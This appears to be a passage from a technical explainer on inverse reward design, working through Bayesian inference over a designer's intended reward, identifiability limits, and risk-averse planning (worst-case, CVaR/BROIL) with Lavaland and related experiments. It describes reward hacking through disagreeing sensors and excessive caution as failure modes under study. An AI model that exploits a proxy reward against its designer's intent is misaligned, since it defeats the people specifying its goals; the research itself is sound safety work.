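Alice could have written either of two proxies. For simplicity, the first always makes the robot take A and the second always makes it take B. She wrote the first. The robot considers four candidates for her true reward, all equally likely at first, and β is 1.

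| Candidate | Weights (dirt, grass, lava) | True score of A | True score of B | Probability of writing the proxy that yields A | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava neutral | (−1, −2, 0) | −4 | −5 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Lava bad | (−1, −2, −10) | −4 | −5 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Lava good | (−1, −2, +10) | −4 | −5 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Grass tolerable | (−1, −0.2, 0) | −4 | −1.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The designer model gives the probability of writing the proxy under each candidate, called the likelihood. For each of the three lava candidates, the likelihood is e⁻⁴ ÷ (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵) = 0.73, and for "grass tolerable" it is e⁻⁴ ÷ (e⁻⁴ + e⁻¹·⁴) = 0.07. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Since the priors are equal, each candidate's posterior is its likelihood divided by the sum of all four likelihoods, 2.26.

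A designer who hardly minded grass would probably have written the other proxy, so the probability of that candidate falls from 25% to 3%. The three candidates that disagree only about lava are still equally likely. The robot has learned something about grass but nothing about lava. Its probabilities represent this remaining uncertainty, which will matter when it plans a route past lava.

β affects how fast the robot learns about grass. At β = 0.1, the posteriors are 0.26 for each lava candidate and 0.22 for "grass tolerable". At β = 5, they are 0.33 for each lava candidate and less than one in a million for "grass tolerable". But the three lava candidates remain equally probable at every value of β.

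The posterior also doesn't depend directly on the numbers in Alice's proxy. As long as the robot still took path A, the posterior would be the same if she had written −3 for each grass cell, or −300, or even +50 for lava. This stops the robot from inferring anything from a 0 for lava that Alice never thought about. But it also discards any information in the size of the grass penalty, even if she chose it carefully.

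The posterior does depend on the list of proxies she could have written. Suppose there were ten, nine of which yield A. The posterior for "grass tolerable" would then be 0.12 instead of 0.03, because a designer who didn't mind grass would still write one of those nine about 40% of the time. Jeon and colleagues note that this kind of choice set is risky because the robot never observes the options the person had in mind. If it guesses them wrongly, it can infer the wrong reward.

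### The normalising constant

With many proxies available, the posterior is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) ÷ Z̃(w)] × P(w), where Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ(v)) dv.

The variable v runs over all the proxies the designer could have written, and φ(v) gives the average feature counts that v would produce in training. If the set of proxies is finite, the integral is a sum. The normalising constant Z̃(w) makes the probabilities of all the proxies add up to 1.

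In the example, path A scores −4 under every candidate, so the numerator is always e⁻⁴ and the candidates differ only in Z̃(w). Z̃(w) is 0.025 for the three lava candidates and 0.265 for "grass tolerable". The difference comes from the alternative path, which scores −5 under the lava candidates, making −4 a good score by comparison, and −1.4 under "grass tolerable", making −4 a poor one.

Z̃(w) is also the hard part to compute. Bayesian statisticians often avoid computing such constants by using the Metropolis algorithm, which draws samples from a posterior by moving from one candidate to another. It accepts or rejects each move based on the ratio of the posterior at the two candidates, so any factor that is the same for both cancels out. But Z̃(w) differs between candidates, so it stays in the ratio.

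The name for this difficulty comes from Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay's *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2012, first released in 2006). They call a posterior doubly intractable because a sampler of this kind is exact only after infinitely many steps, and each step needs a constant that is infeasible to compute. *On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* (2013) describes the problem as two unknown quantities: the overall probability of the data, which is commonly unknown and usually causes no trouble, and the normalising constant that depends on the parameters.

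In inverse reward design, computing even one term of Z̃(w) takes a lot of computation, because finding φ(v) means solving a planning problem to see how the robot would behave under v. This difficulty is in addition to the statistical one that "doubly intractable" describes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce the phrase while discussing the planning problem, so a reader could take "doubly" to mean an integral with a planning problem inside it.

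Murray and colleagues' exchange algorithm cancels the constant. Whenever the sampler considers moving to a new candidate, it also generates a fake data set from that candidate, and the ratio of the two constants drops out of the comparison. The fake data must be an exact draw from the model. Alice's robot would have to draw a proxy exactly as a designer with the candidate true weights would write it, which is itself difficult when the set of proxies is large. Statisticians are still working on the general problem, for example in *Exact and Approximate MCMC for Doubly-intractable Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025).

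The behaviour φ(v) depends on the proxy v but not on the candidate true reward w, so the robot can plan once for each proxy and reuse the result for every candidate. Mindermann and colleagues note that considering more true rewards therefore requires no more planning. For an experiment with exact inference, they limited the proxies and the candidate true rewards to the same set of 10,000. This requires planning 10,000 times and then evaluating w·φ(v) 100 million times, which takes little computation by comparison.

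### Approximating the constant with a sample of proxies

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two ways to approximate Z̃(w). One is to draw a random sample of weights w₀, …, w_N₋₁ and add up their terms:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the feature counts the robot gets by optimising wᵢ, and φ_w is what it gets by optimising the candidate w itself.

One copy of the paper prints the first term as w·φ_w, without the exponential. This must be a misprint, because the constant could then be negative. For "grass tolerable", which favours path B, the first term would be −1.4, and adding a sampled proxy that yields A would bring the total to −1.38. Another copy has the exponential. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses a similar estimate with the exponential in every term, averaging over sampled proxies and then running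 the Metropolis algorithm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included the extra term for w because they found that it helped in practice. The example suggests why. If the sample contains a single proxy, and that proxy yields path A, then without the extra term every candidate's likelihood is e⁻⁴ ÷ e⁻⁴ = 1, so the robot learns nothing. With the term, the estimate for "grass tolerable" includes path B, which scores higher than A under that candidate. The candidate's likelihood is then 0.07, against 0.5 for each of the others, and its posterior is 0.04, close to the exact 0.03. The extra term ensures that the robot compares Alice's proxy with at least one good alternative for each candidate.

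### Treating the proxy as a set of demonstrations

The other approximation replaces the integral over proxies with one over paths:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This turns the problem into maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a demonstrator takes path ξ with a probability proportional to exp(w·φ(ξ)), the same formula that the designer model uses for the robot. With the new constant, the likelihood becomes

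exp(β w·φ̃) ÷ Z(w) = [exp(w·φ̃) ÷ ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ]^β.

The expression in square brackets is the likelihood of one demonstration with feature counts φ̃, so raising it to the power β gives the likelihood of β such demonstrations. The robot therefore works out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's proxy, then infers a reward as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The value of β is larger when the robot trusts Alice more as a designer.

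In the example, each path corresponds to one proxy, so the approximation is exact at β = 1. At β = 2, the approximation gives the lava candidates a likelihood of 0.73² = 0.53, whereas the designer model gives 0.88. But the posteriors barely differ, with "grass tolerable" getting 0.3% instead of 0.2%.

The gap is larger when several proxies lead to the same path. If nine of ten proxies yield A, the designer model gives "grass tolerable" a posterior of 0.12 at β = 1. The approximation still gives 0.03 because it counts paths, and there are still two.

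Jeon and colleagues describe both methods as cases of one model, in which a person chooses from a set of options and each option corresponds to some robot behaviour. Someone giving a demonstration chooses among all possible paths, and each path corresponds to itself. A designer chooses among proxies, and each proxy corresponds to the behaviour it produces in training. Someone with an off switch chooses between letting the robot carry on and having it stay where it is. Each kind of choice gives a likelihood over the same rewards, so a robot can multiply the likelihoods together and learn from several kinds of evidence at once.

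### What training can and cannot reveal

The lava result does not depend on the numbers in the example. Dividing the top and bottom of the designer model by exp(β w·φ̃) gives

P(w̃ | w, M̃) = 1 ÷ ∫ exp(β w·(φ(v) − φ̃)) dv.

The candidate w now appears only in products with φ(v) − φ̃, which is the difference between the feature counts of some other available behaviour and those of the behaviour Alice chose. The span of these differences is the set of all weighted sums of them. Let u be a change to the weights that is at right angles to the span, so that u·d = 0 for every difference d. Then w and w + u have the same likelihood, and Bayes' rule gives

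P(w + u | w̃, M̃) ÷ P(w + u) = P(w | w̃, M̃) ÷ P(w).

Observing the proxy multiplies the probabilities of w and w + u by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the prior, however large β is.

In the example, the only difference between the paths is A − B = (3, −2, 0). A change to the lava weight alone is at right angles to this difference, so the robot cannot learn anything about lava from the training environment. The same is true of a change in the direction (2, 3, 0). The weights (−3, −5, 0) give A a score of −12 and B a score of −13, which are one point apart, as they are under (−1, −2, 0). Even for dirt and grass, then, the robot has learned only about the trade-off between three cells of dirt and two of grass. It has learned nothing about the target either, since both paths reach it. It would learn about the target if Alice could also have written a proxy that left the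 robot standing still.

This covers two of the mismatches described earlier. A feature that never occurs in training has a zero in every difference. Two features that always coincide have equal entries in every difference, so how weight is split between them remains undetermined.

Inverse reward design also can't infer how the designer values a feature that is present in training but doesn't vary between the available behaviours. If every route had to cross exactly one lava cell at the gate, the lava count would be 1 on every path, and the difference in lava count between any two paths would be 0.

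When the prior links one weight to another, the probabilities for a weight can change without any direct evidence about it. In the example, two of the four candidates had a lava weight of 0, so the probability of that weight began at 50%. It fell to about 35% (0.32 + 0.03), although the training environment contained no evidence about lava. This happened because one of those two candidates was "grass tolerable", which the evidence about grass nearly ruled out. Among candidates that agree about grass, the odds did not change. A prior that links weights can be useful, for instance if people who dislike grass also tend to dislike mud, but conclusions based on the link are reliable only if the assumed link is accurate.

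Weights that do affect the differences may still be poorly determined. A fifth candidate with a grass weight of −20 would have a likelihood of almost 1, higher than the 0.73 for a weight of −2. Alice's choice is evidence that grass is bad enough to justify the longer route, but it sets no upper limit on how bad it is.

For a perfect designer, the limit as β goes to infinity, the likelihood becomes a yes-or-no test of whether A scores at least as high as B, which means 3w_dirt ≥ 2w_grass. This test cuts the space of weights in half. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly states, for demonstrations, that the weights that make a policy optimal are those that pass a set of such tests, one for each comparison between an optimal action and an alternative.

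### Shifting the features

The same argument proves Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Proposition 1. Adding the same vector φ₀ to the feature counts of every path in the training environment does not change the posterior, because the likelihood depends only on the differences in feature counts between paths, which stay the same.

In the paper's own proof, the shift adds the same amount to every path's score, so it doesn't change the robot's behaviour under any proxy. It also multiplies both the numerator and every term of Z̃(w) by exp(β w·φ₀), so this factor cancels. The same argument works for the constant from inverse reinforcement learning.

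Suppose a faulty counter adds 5 to each feature, so that A becomes (9, 5, 5) and B becomes (6, 7, 5). Their scores are then 31 and 30 under "lava good", and −69 and −70 under "lava bad". A is still one point ahead in both cases, so both likelihoods remain 0.73. A robot that skipped the normalising constant would compare e³¹ with e⁻⁶⁹ and become almost certain that Alice meant "lava good", only because that reward gives high scores to everything.

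### More environments

Since the ambiguity depends on the training environment, a designer can reduce it by using more than one. Ratner and colleagues have her write a separate proxy for each of several environments. They assume that, given the true reward, she writes each one independently of the others, so the robot can multiply the likelihoods:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N) × P(w)

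Each environment adds its own differences to the span. If one environment offered a choice between a short path over lava and a longer one over dirt, the lava weight would begin to matter.

Very little ambiguity would remain if the designer could use every possible environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers a robot that can observe optimal behaviour in every environment, with any known reward added to the unknown one. If the unknown reward gives a number to each state, the robot could distinguish any two candidates unless they differed by the same constant in every state. Alice's lava problem therefore comes from where she tested the robot, and better tests could solve it.

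Within a single environment, though, no amount of evidence about behaviour is enough to determine the intended reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes what remains unknown even when the robot knows a nearly optimal agent's complete policy. Two rewards lead to the same policy if they differ by potential shaping, which in the simplest case gives a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving. They also lead to the same policy if they differ only in how they divide reward among an action's possible results, with the average unchanged. Inverse reward design has the same limits because it uses the proxy only through the behaviour it produces. Alice gave her robot a complete reward function, but the robot learns no more from it than it could from watching ideal driving in the training environment.

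### The analogy with language

People interpret one another in a similar way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are. The sentence would still be true if all were red, but listeners assume that a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists call this kind of reasoning pragmatics, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their method as pragmatic interpretation applied to rewards.

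The Rational Speech Act model expresses this reasoning in probabilities. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants to pick out one of them with a single word.

A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of one half. The speaker chooses words according to how well they would guide this listener. For the blue circle, "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time, so she says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third, if the parameter corresponding to β is set to 1. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so she says each half the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" works backward from these probabilities and gives the square 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.33) = 60% and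 the circle 40%.

| In language | In inverse reward design |
|---|---|
| What the speaker means | The true reward |
| What she says | The proxy reward |
| What else she could have said | The other proxies in R̃ |
| A literal listener | A robot that simply maximises the proxy |
| A pragmatic listener | A robot that infers a posterior over true rewards |

The same reasoning applies to instructions given to robots. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. A robot that never moves obeys this instruction, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so.

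Alice's silence about lava doesn't mean she is indifferent to it, even though "some" can imply "not all". A listener can infer "not all" because the speaker had a reason to say "all" if it was true, since it would have told the listener more. Alice had no such reason to mention lava. In her training environment, a proxy with a lava penalty and one without it led to the same driving, so her choice between them is no evidence of what she wanted.

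Even if writing extra terms took effort, the robot would still learn nothing from Alice not mentioning lava. The Rational Speech Act model can penalize longer utterances, and a designer model could penalize longer proxies in the same way. This would make Alice less likely to mention lava, but by the same factor whether she hated it or loved it.

The answer would be different if Alice had been thinking of places with lava when she wrote the reward. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies how much a listener needs to know about the situations a speaker has in mind. In the paper's simulations, a speaker advises a listener who is picking mushrooms. She can name a mushroom to pick or give the value of a feature, such as −2 for blue. She chooses whatever will lead the listener to the best mushrooms, either in the patch in front of them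 or over some number of patches she cannot yet see. When she considers only the present patch and the listener knows this, his inference is equivalent to inverse reward design.

A speaker who thinks only of the present patch sometimes exaggerates a feature's value, because that gets the listener to the right mushroom there. Pragmatic listeners who knew how far ahead she was thinking did better in later patches than literal listeners, and their advantage was largest when she wasn't trying to give general advice. But when she was thinking only of the present patch and the listener assumed she was thinking further ahead, he read too much into her words and did worse than a literal listener. Sumers and colleagues avoided this by having the listener infer both the rewards and how far ahead she was thinking, which made his conclusions about the rewards more cautious.

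## How should the agent act on its uncertainty, and did this work in experiments?

The worked example left Alice's robot with four candidate rewards. Three have a posterior of 0.32 each and differ on whether lava is neutral, bad or good. The fourth, "grass tolerable", has a posterior of 0.03. Suppose the robot enters a test environment with two paths to the target. The short path crosses 2 dirt cells and 1 lava cell, and the long path crosses 6 dirt cells.

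| Candidate | Posterior | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava neutral | 0.32 | −2 | −6 |
| Lava bad | 0.32 | −12 | −6 |
| Lava good | 0.32 | +8 | −6 |
| Grass tolerable | 0.03 | −2 | −6 |
| Expected score | | −2 | −6 |
| Worst case | | −12 | −6 |

A robot that maximises its expected reward takes the short path through the lava, despite being unsure about lava's weight, because −2 is better than −6. The good and bad possibilities for lava cancel out, leaving an average weight of 0, the same as in Alice's proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over linear rewards always amounts to planning with a single reward that has the average weights.

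To stay safe, the robot therefore needs risk-averse planning as well as inference. This means choosing actions that do acceptably even under the worse of the rewards it still thinks possible. In the simplest version, the robot compares the worst cases of the two routes, −12 and −6, and goes round.

Averaging can also keep the robot out of the lava if the prior is pessimistic enough. If "lava bad" gave lava a weight of −30 instead of −10, the average lava weight would be about −6.5, and an averaging robot would go around. But its safety would then depend on someone's guess about how bad unfamiliar terrain could be, and the training environment offers no evidence about that.

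Another option is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the average reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of an agent that learns a reward from demonstrations that leave the value of one tile unknown. Under the average reward, cutting through the tile was worth 8.0 and going round 5.2, so the agent cut through. When the agent maximised the average minus two standard deviations, the value of cutting through fell to 2.7, and the agent went round. For Alice's robot, a penalty of half a standard deviation is just enough to change the decision.

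Such a penalty also lowers the score of a path that might turn out better than expected. Suppose lava were worth either 0 or +20, with equal probability. The short path would score −2 or +18, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 10. Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean gives −12, so the robot would take the long path, which scores −6, even though the short path is better in both cases. A worst-case planner would compare −2 with −6 and take the short path.

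Under either method, caution can lower the robot's score. In the original example, going round the lava saves 6 points if lava is bad, but loses 4 if it is neutral and 14 if it is good. Given the robot's probabilities for these three cases, going round lowers its score by 4 points on average but rules out a score of −12.

### Worst case per path and per time step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of weights w₁, …, w_N from its posterior and plan for the worst of them. It can judge a whole path by one reward, whichever is worst for that path:

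ξ* = argmax over ξ of [min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ)]

It can also take the worst reward separately at each time step, where s_t is the state at step t:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of Σ_t [min over i of wᵢ·φ(s_t)]

The per-step version is more cautious. Suppose a path crosses one cell of lava and one of ash, both unfamiliar. One sampled reward function gives lava −10 and ash 0, and another gives lava 0 and ash −10. The path's worst total is −10 under any single reward function, but −20 if the robot assumes the worst one at each step. If a safe path scored −15, the robot would cross the unfamiliar cells under the whole-path version and avoid them under the per-step version.

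The per-step version is also easier to compute. Each state gets a fixed score, the lowest it receives under any sampled reward, and the robot can plan with these scores as with an ordinary reward. The worst case for a whole path doesn't break down into scores for individual states, so ordinary planning methods don't apply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest linear programming instead.

In tests, the robot avoided lava much more reliably when it took the worst case at each step rather than over a whole path. "Inverse Reward Design" suggests a possible reason, which is that the robot only has a sample of rewards. At each step, different sampled rewards can supply the worst case for different types of cell, whereas over a whole path, a single sampled reward has to capture the worst case for every type at once.

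Suppose, for example, that there are four unfamiliar terrains, and that under a reward drawn from the posterior each is bad with probability 1/3, independently of the others. In a sample of 10 rewards, the chance that at least one reward makes all four terrains bad is 12%. The chance that every terrain is bad under at least one of the 10 rewards, not necessarily the same one, is 93%. So part of the per-step version's advantage is that it makes up for a crude approximation of the posterior.

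### Why a cautious planner needs a reference point

Unlike an averaging planner, a worst-case planner has the problem that its choice depends on the zero point used for the feature counts. The counts of dirt, grass and lava are (2, 0, 1) for the short path and (6, 0, 0) for the long one. If the software instead measures them relative to the short path, they become (0, 0, 0) for the short path and (4, 0, −1) for the long one.

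Under each candidate reward, the same path still scores higher by the same margin. But the short path now scores 0 under every candidate, while the long path scores −4 if lava is neutral, +6 if it is bad and −14 if it is good. The short path now has the better worst case, 0 against −14, so the cautious robot takes it and drives into the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this problem for any choice between two actions. If one action's features are all zero, a worst-case planner chooses it unless the other action is better under every reward in the posterior. The zero point is usually arbitrary, and the inference doesn't help set it, because shifting the features in training leaves the posterior unchanged.

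The robot therefore has to compare each path's score with something. For each sampled reward wᵢ, it subtracts a reference value cᵢ and then looks for the path with the best worst case of wᵢ·φ(ξ) − cᵢ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The initial state.** The state where the robot starts scores 0 under every reward. When the robot is very unsure about everything else, it tends to stay where it is.
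- **The training feature counts.** The reference value is the score of the behaviour that the proxy produced in training, wᵢ·φ̃. When unsure, the robot tries to do something similar to what it did there.
- **The other available paths.** The reference value is cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ. The adjusted score is then the log of the probability that a nearly optimal robot with reward wᵢ would take the path. It favours paths that compare well with the alternatives under every reward.

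In Alice's example, the reference point decides whether the robot crosses the lava:

| Reference point | Worst case, short path | Worst case, long path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | −12 | −6 | Long path |
| Training feature counts | −8 | −2 | Long path |
| Other available paths | −6 | −14 | Short path |

The original scores already use the initial state as the reference, because a robot that stays put crosses no cells and scores 0. In training, the robot took path A, which scores −4 under every candidate. Subtracting that score raises both worst cases by 4.

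When the robot compares a path with the other available paths, the adjusted score is roughly the negative of the path's regret. Crossing the lava could leave the robot as much as 6 points short of the best choice, and going round could leave it as much as 14 short, so a robot that minimizes its worst regret crosses. This choice is cautious in the sense that it guards against missing something good as well as against meeting something bad.

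In the experiments, the training feature counts worked best as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the training and test maps were similar. Even with lava on the map, the robot could usually find a path much like those it took in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation, and a different reference point would probably work better in a test environment where the robot could do nothing like what it did in training.

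### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the whole method in Lavaland, a set of grid maps based on Alice's story. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, with dirt and grass in the same ratio as before (66.5% and 28.5%). The map generator made neighbouring cells more likely to match, so terrain tends to form patches.

They ran four versions of the experiment:

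| Condition | What the robot perceives | What the proxy uses |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Named features for grass, dirt, target and lava | The named features |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with named features for grass, dirt and target | The named features |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell | A linear function of the 50 numbers |
| Classifier features | 50 numbers for each cell | The output of a terrain classifier |

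In the side-effects condition, the robot's features include one for lava, but the training map contains no lava, so the robot can't rely on the proxy's lava weight.

In the reward-hacking condition, the two sensors always agree in training. In the test maps, one sensor classifies lava as grass and the other classifies it as the target. Suppose a target is worth +10 and grass −2. A proxy based on the second sensor gives a lava cell +10, but an equally plausible reward based on the first gives it −2. Both give a real target +10. A robot that takes the proxy literally may head for the lava if it is closer, but a worst-case planner prefers the real target, on which both sensors agree.

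The other two conditions are more realistic, because the robot has no lava detector. Each type of terrain produces readings with its own mean and spread. The designer wants to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observations condition, she collects 1,000 sample readings from these terrains and fits a linear reward to them. In the classifier-features condition, she trains a program to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigns the three values to the labels.

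The robot can be cautious about lava here even without a category for it. The three familiar terrains (grass, dirt and the target) constrain the reward in only a few of the 50 directions in which readings can vary, and lava's readings will usually differ from theirs in other directions too. Many sets of weights therefore give the same rewards to the familiar terrains but different rewards to lava, some of them very low.

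Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a literal robot, which maximises the proxy, with robots that planned cautiously using either of their two approximations to the posterior. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched at least one lava cell. The paper shows these shares in a bar chart, without exact figures.

With named features, the robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot in both the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions. The results were similar with raw observations. All the robots did considerably worse with classifier features. The chart's scale runs to 40% for named features and to 80% for the conditions with hidden terrain, which gives a rough idea of the difference.

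The literal robot did worse with a classifier because the classifier has to give every lava cell one of the three familiar labels. A single lava cell labelled "target" can be enough to attract the robot. On a map of 100 cells, 5% lava means five lava cells. If each had a one-in-three chance of being labelled "target", there would be an 87% chance that at least one was.

Inverse reward design did worse for a different reason. The robot considers only rewards that are linear in the 50 readings, but the proxy's behaviour in training came from classifier labels, which are not a linear function of those readings. The robot must first find a linear reward that roughly reproduces the behaviour, then work out which other rewards fit equally well. With raw observations, the proxy is already linear in the readings, so the first step is much easier.

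These results show that the method can work, but not how much its caution hurts performance. The measure counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The paper doesn't report how often the robots reached the target or how long they took. The only unfamiliar terrain was also always bad, so the robots never lost anything good by avoiding it.

The choice of planner may also make the results look better than they should. Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared all six combinations of reference point and worst-case method to find the best one. They used the features of the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions for this comparison, so the success in those two conditions is partly due to tuning.

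Peer reviewers of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liked the idea more than the tests. One described the environments as "simple toy MDPs" and wanted to see a real task with a reward obtained from a human. Another asked what the error bars in the results chart represented, which the published caption doesn't explain.

### The cost of avoiding everything new

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. Krakovna (2018), in *Deep Safety*, a report on the main machine-learning conference of 2017, raised the same objection and called for ways to explore safely. She also doubted that the approach to reward hacking would carry over to complex environments, where it might be much harder to notice that two sensors' readings no longer match.

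Worst-case planning is known to cause excessive caution in other fields too. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, contrast a self-driving car that sees an unknown object in the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the vacuum cleaner should carry on because a mistake would do little harm. Even a car can be too cautious, for example if it never merges onto a busy highway.

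Worst-case planning can't make this distinction because it ignores how likely the worst case is. Suppose the robot thought there was a 99% chance that lava is neutral and a 1% chance that it is bad. The worst case for the short path would still be −12, so the robot would go around the lava.

In practice, the robot would be more cautious if it sampled more rewards. A sample of 10 would include the bad candidate only about 10% of the time, while a sample of 1,000 would almost always include it.

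### Conditional value at risk

Brown and colleagues replace the worst case with conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance. It is the average result in the worst few per cent of cases. A parameter α sets how many cases count. At α = 0.95, CVaR is the average over the worst 5%. For a quantity X, such as a path's score under an uncertain reward, the general definition is

CVaR_α(X) = max over σ of [σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] ÷ (1 − α)].

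Here σ ends up at the threshold that marks off the worst cases, and the second term accounts for how far below it they fall. The threshold itself is a simpler measure, called value at risk. It ignores how far below the threshold the worst cases fall, so a policy can score well on it despite risking a rare catastrophe. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is also computationally very hard in general, whereas a linear program can efficiently find the one with the best CVaR.

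If there is a 1% chance that lava is bad, the worst 5% of the short path's scores consist of 1% at −12 and 4% at −2, which gives a CVaR of −4. This is better than the −6 for going round, so the robot crosses. If the chance were above 2%, the CVaR would fall below −6 and the robot would go round.

Brown and colleagues also let the user mix caution with ordinary averaging. Their method, BROIL, maximises

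λ × E[ψ] + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α(ψ),

where ψ is the policy's score under an uncertain reward and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the robot simply averages, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. With the original posterior and α = 0.95, the worst 5% of the short path's scores are all −12. The short path is then worth −2λ − 12(1 − λ), or 10λ − 12, so the robot crosses the lava if λ is above 0.6.

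One experiment tested BROIL on a factory deciding when to replace the parts of ageing machines. Replacing parts is expensive, while the cost of doing nothing is low on average but has a small chance of being very high, especially for old machines. With 2,000 sampled rewards and λ = 1, the best policy never replaced anything. At λ = 0, it always replaced the parts of the oldest machines and sometimes those of machines one or two stages younger. Values of λ in between made the worst 1% of results much better and the average slightly worse.

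Their other experiment is closer to Alice's problem. A robot watched someone cross a grid while keeping to white cells and avoiding red ones. It then started in a corner that the demonstration hadn't covered, where the shortest way out ran through red. When it averaged over the 2,000 rewards it had inferred, it took the shortcut. Surprisingly, it also cut through one red cell when it was as cautious as possible, because the reward for white cells was uncertain too and a long walk over them might have turned out worse.

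The robot avoided red cells completely once Brown and colleagues scored it relative to the demonstrator, who had visited only white cells. The main risk was now that red might be terrible, while the penalty for white mattered less because the demonstrator had incurred it too. The reference point that worked best in Lavaland had the same form, but it used the behaviour that the proxy produced in training instead of a person's demonstration. As λ rose, the robot became more willing to take the shortcut.

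BROIL did better than an older worst-case method and a method that ignores risk, both on average and in the worst cases. The worst-case method also avoided red, but it tried to match the demonstrator's feature counts exactly, so it moved rather randomly and didn't always finish quickly. The comparison favours BROIL somewhat, because Brown and colleagues scored every method on the same 2,000 inferred rewards that BROIL had optimised for, rather than on a separate true reward.

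BROIL could use a posterior from inverse reward design, but Brown and colleagues left that for future work. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to tasks with continuous states and actions, such as controlling a moving robot, which the original linear program can't handle.

CVaR lets Alice adjust how cautious the robot is, but it doesn't help the robot tell lava from gold. If she sets λ low enough to keep the robot out of the lava, the robot will also avoid unfamiliar terrain that it considers equally likely to be good or bad, even when that terrain is good. She has to choose λ according to how much is at stake, which may vary from trivial to deadly within a single trip.

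### Being cautious only where it is needed

An agent can also avoid needless caution by recognising familiar situations. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) tested this with images of handwritten digits. The agent earns 1 point for naming the digit correctly and nothing for a wrong answer. It can also "ask for help", which always earns 0.25. After training, it sees pictures of clothing and letters, for which it has never received a reward.

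The agent represents its uncertainty with a large collection of neural networks, each trained separately to predict rewards from the same digits. Their predictions are similar for digits and the help option, but often differ on which answer would earn a point for a picture of a shoe. The agent repeatedly samples N of these networks and improves its policy under the k that give it the lowest scores. With k = N it plans for the average case, and with k = 1 and a large N it plans for something close to the worst case. As N grows, the method approximates CVaR for the worst k/N of cases.

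With k = 1 and N = 20, the cautious agent asked for help on 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters, but on only about 2% of new images of digits. The letters it didn't ask for help with, such as "o" and "s", looked like digits. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help on about 2% of the clothing images. Nobody had told the cautious agent which option was safe, but it had learned that asking for help always gave the same reward.

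These figures are for an agent that treated each image as a separate decision. When the agent used the networks that were most pessimistic on average over the whole set of clothing images, it asked for help on only 29% of them. This resembles the difference in Lavaland between taking the worst case for each step and for a whole path, because a network that is pessimistic about one shoe may be optimistic about the next.

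Caution has less downside in the experiment than in Alice's problem, because the agent always has an option with a known, positive reward and loses at most 0.75 points by choosing it. The robot on the lava map has no such option unless a safe detour exists. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) applies the same method to environments where the agent may never learn the reward of an unfamiliar state, so the agent can't count on correcting its caution later.

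In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) study an idealised agent that plans for the worst of a set of models of the world. This discourages it from exploring, so at any step it may let a mentor, such as a human, act in its place. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers falls to zero. The agent therefore gets past its initial caution without trying dangerous things itself, but it needs a mentor who already knows how to act safely.

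A cautious robot also gives up less reward as it learns more about the reward function. *Risk Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a small project posted on an online forum, combined cautious planning with questions to a simulated designer in 12-by-12 grids. While the reward function was still uncertain, the cautious planner earned less than one that averaged over the possible reward functions, though its choices involved less uncertainty about the reward. Once the questions had resolved this uncertainty, both planners did about equally well. Subtracting a mild variance penalty gave lower regret than planning for the worst case.

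## What happens when the agent's own feature set lacks what matters?

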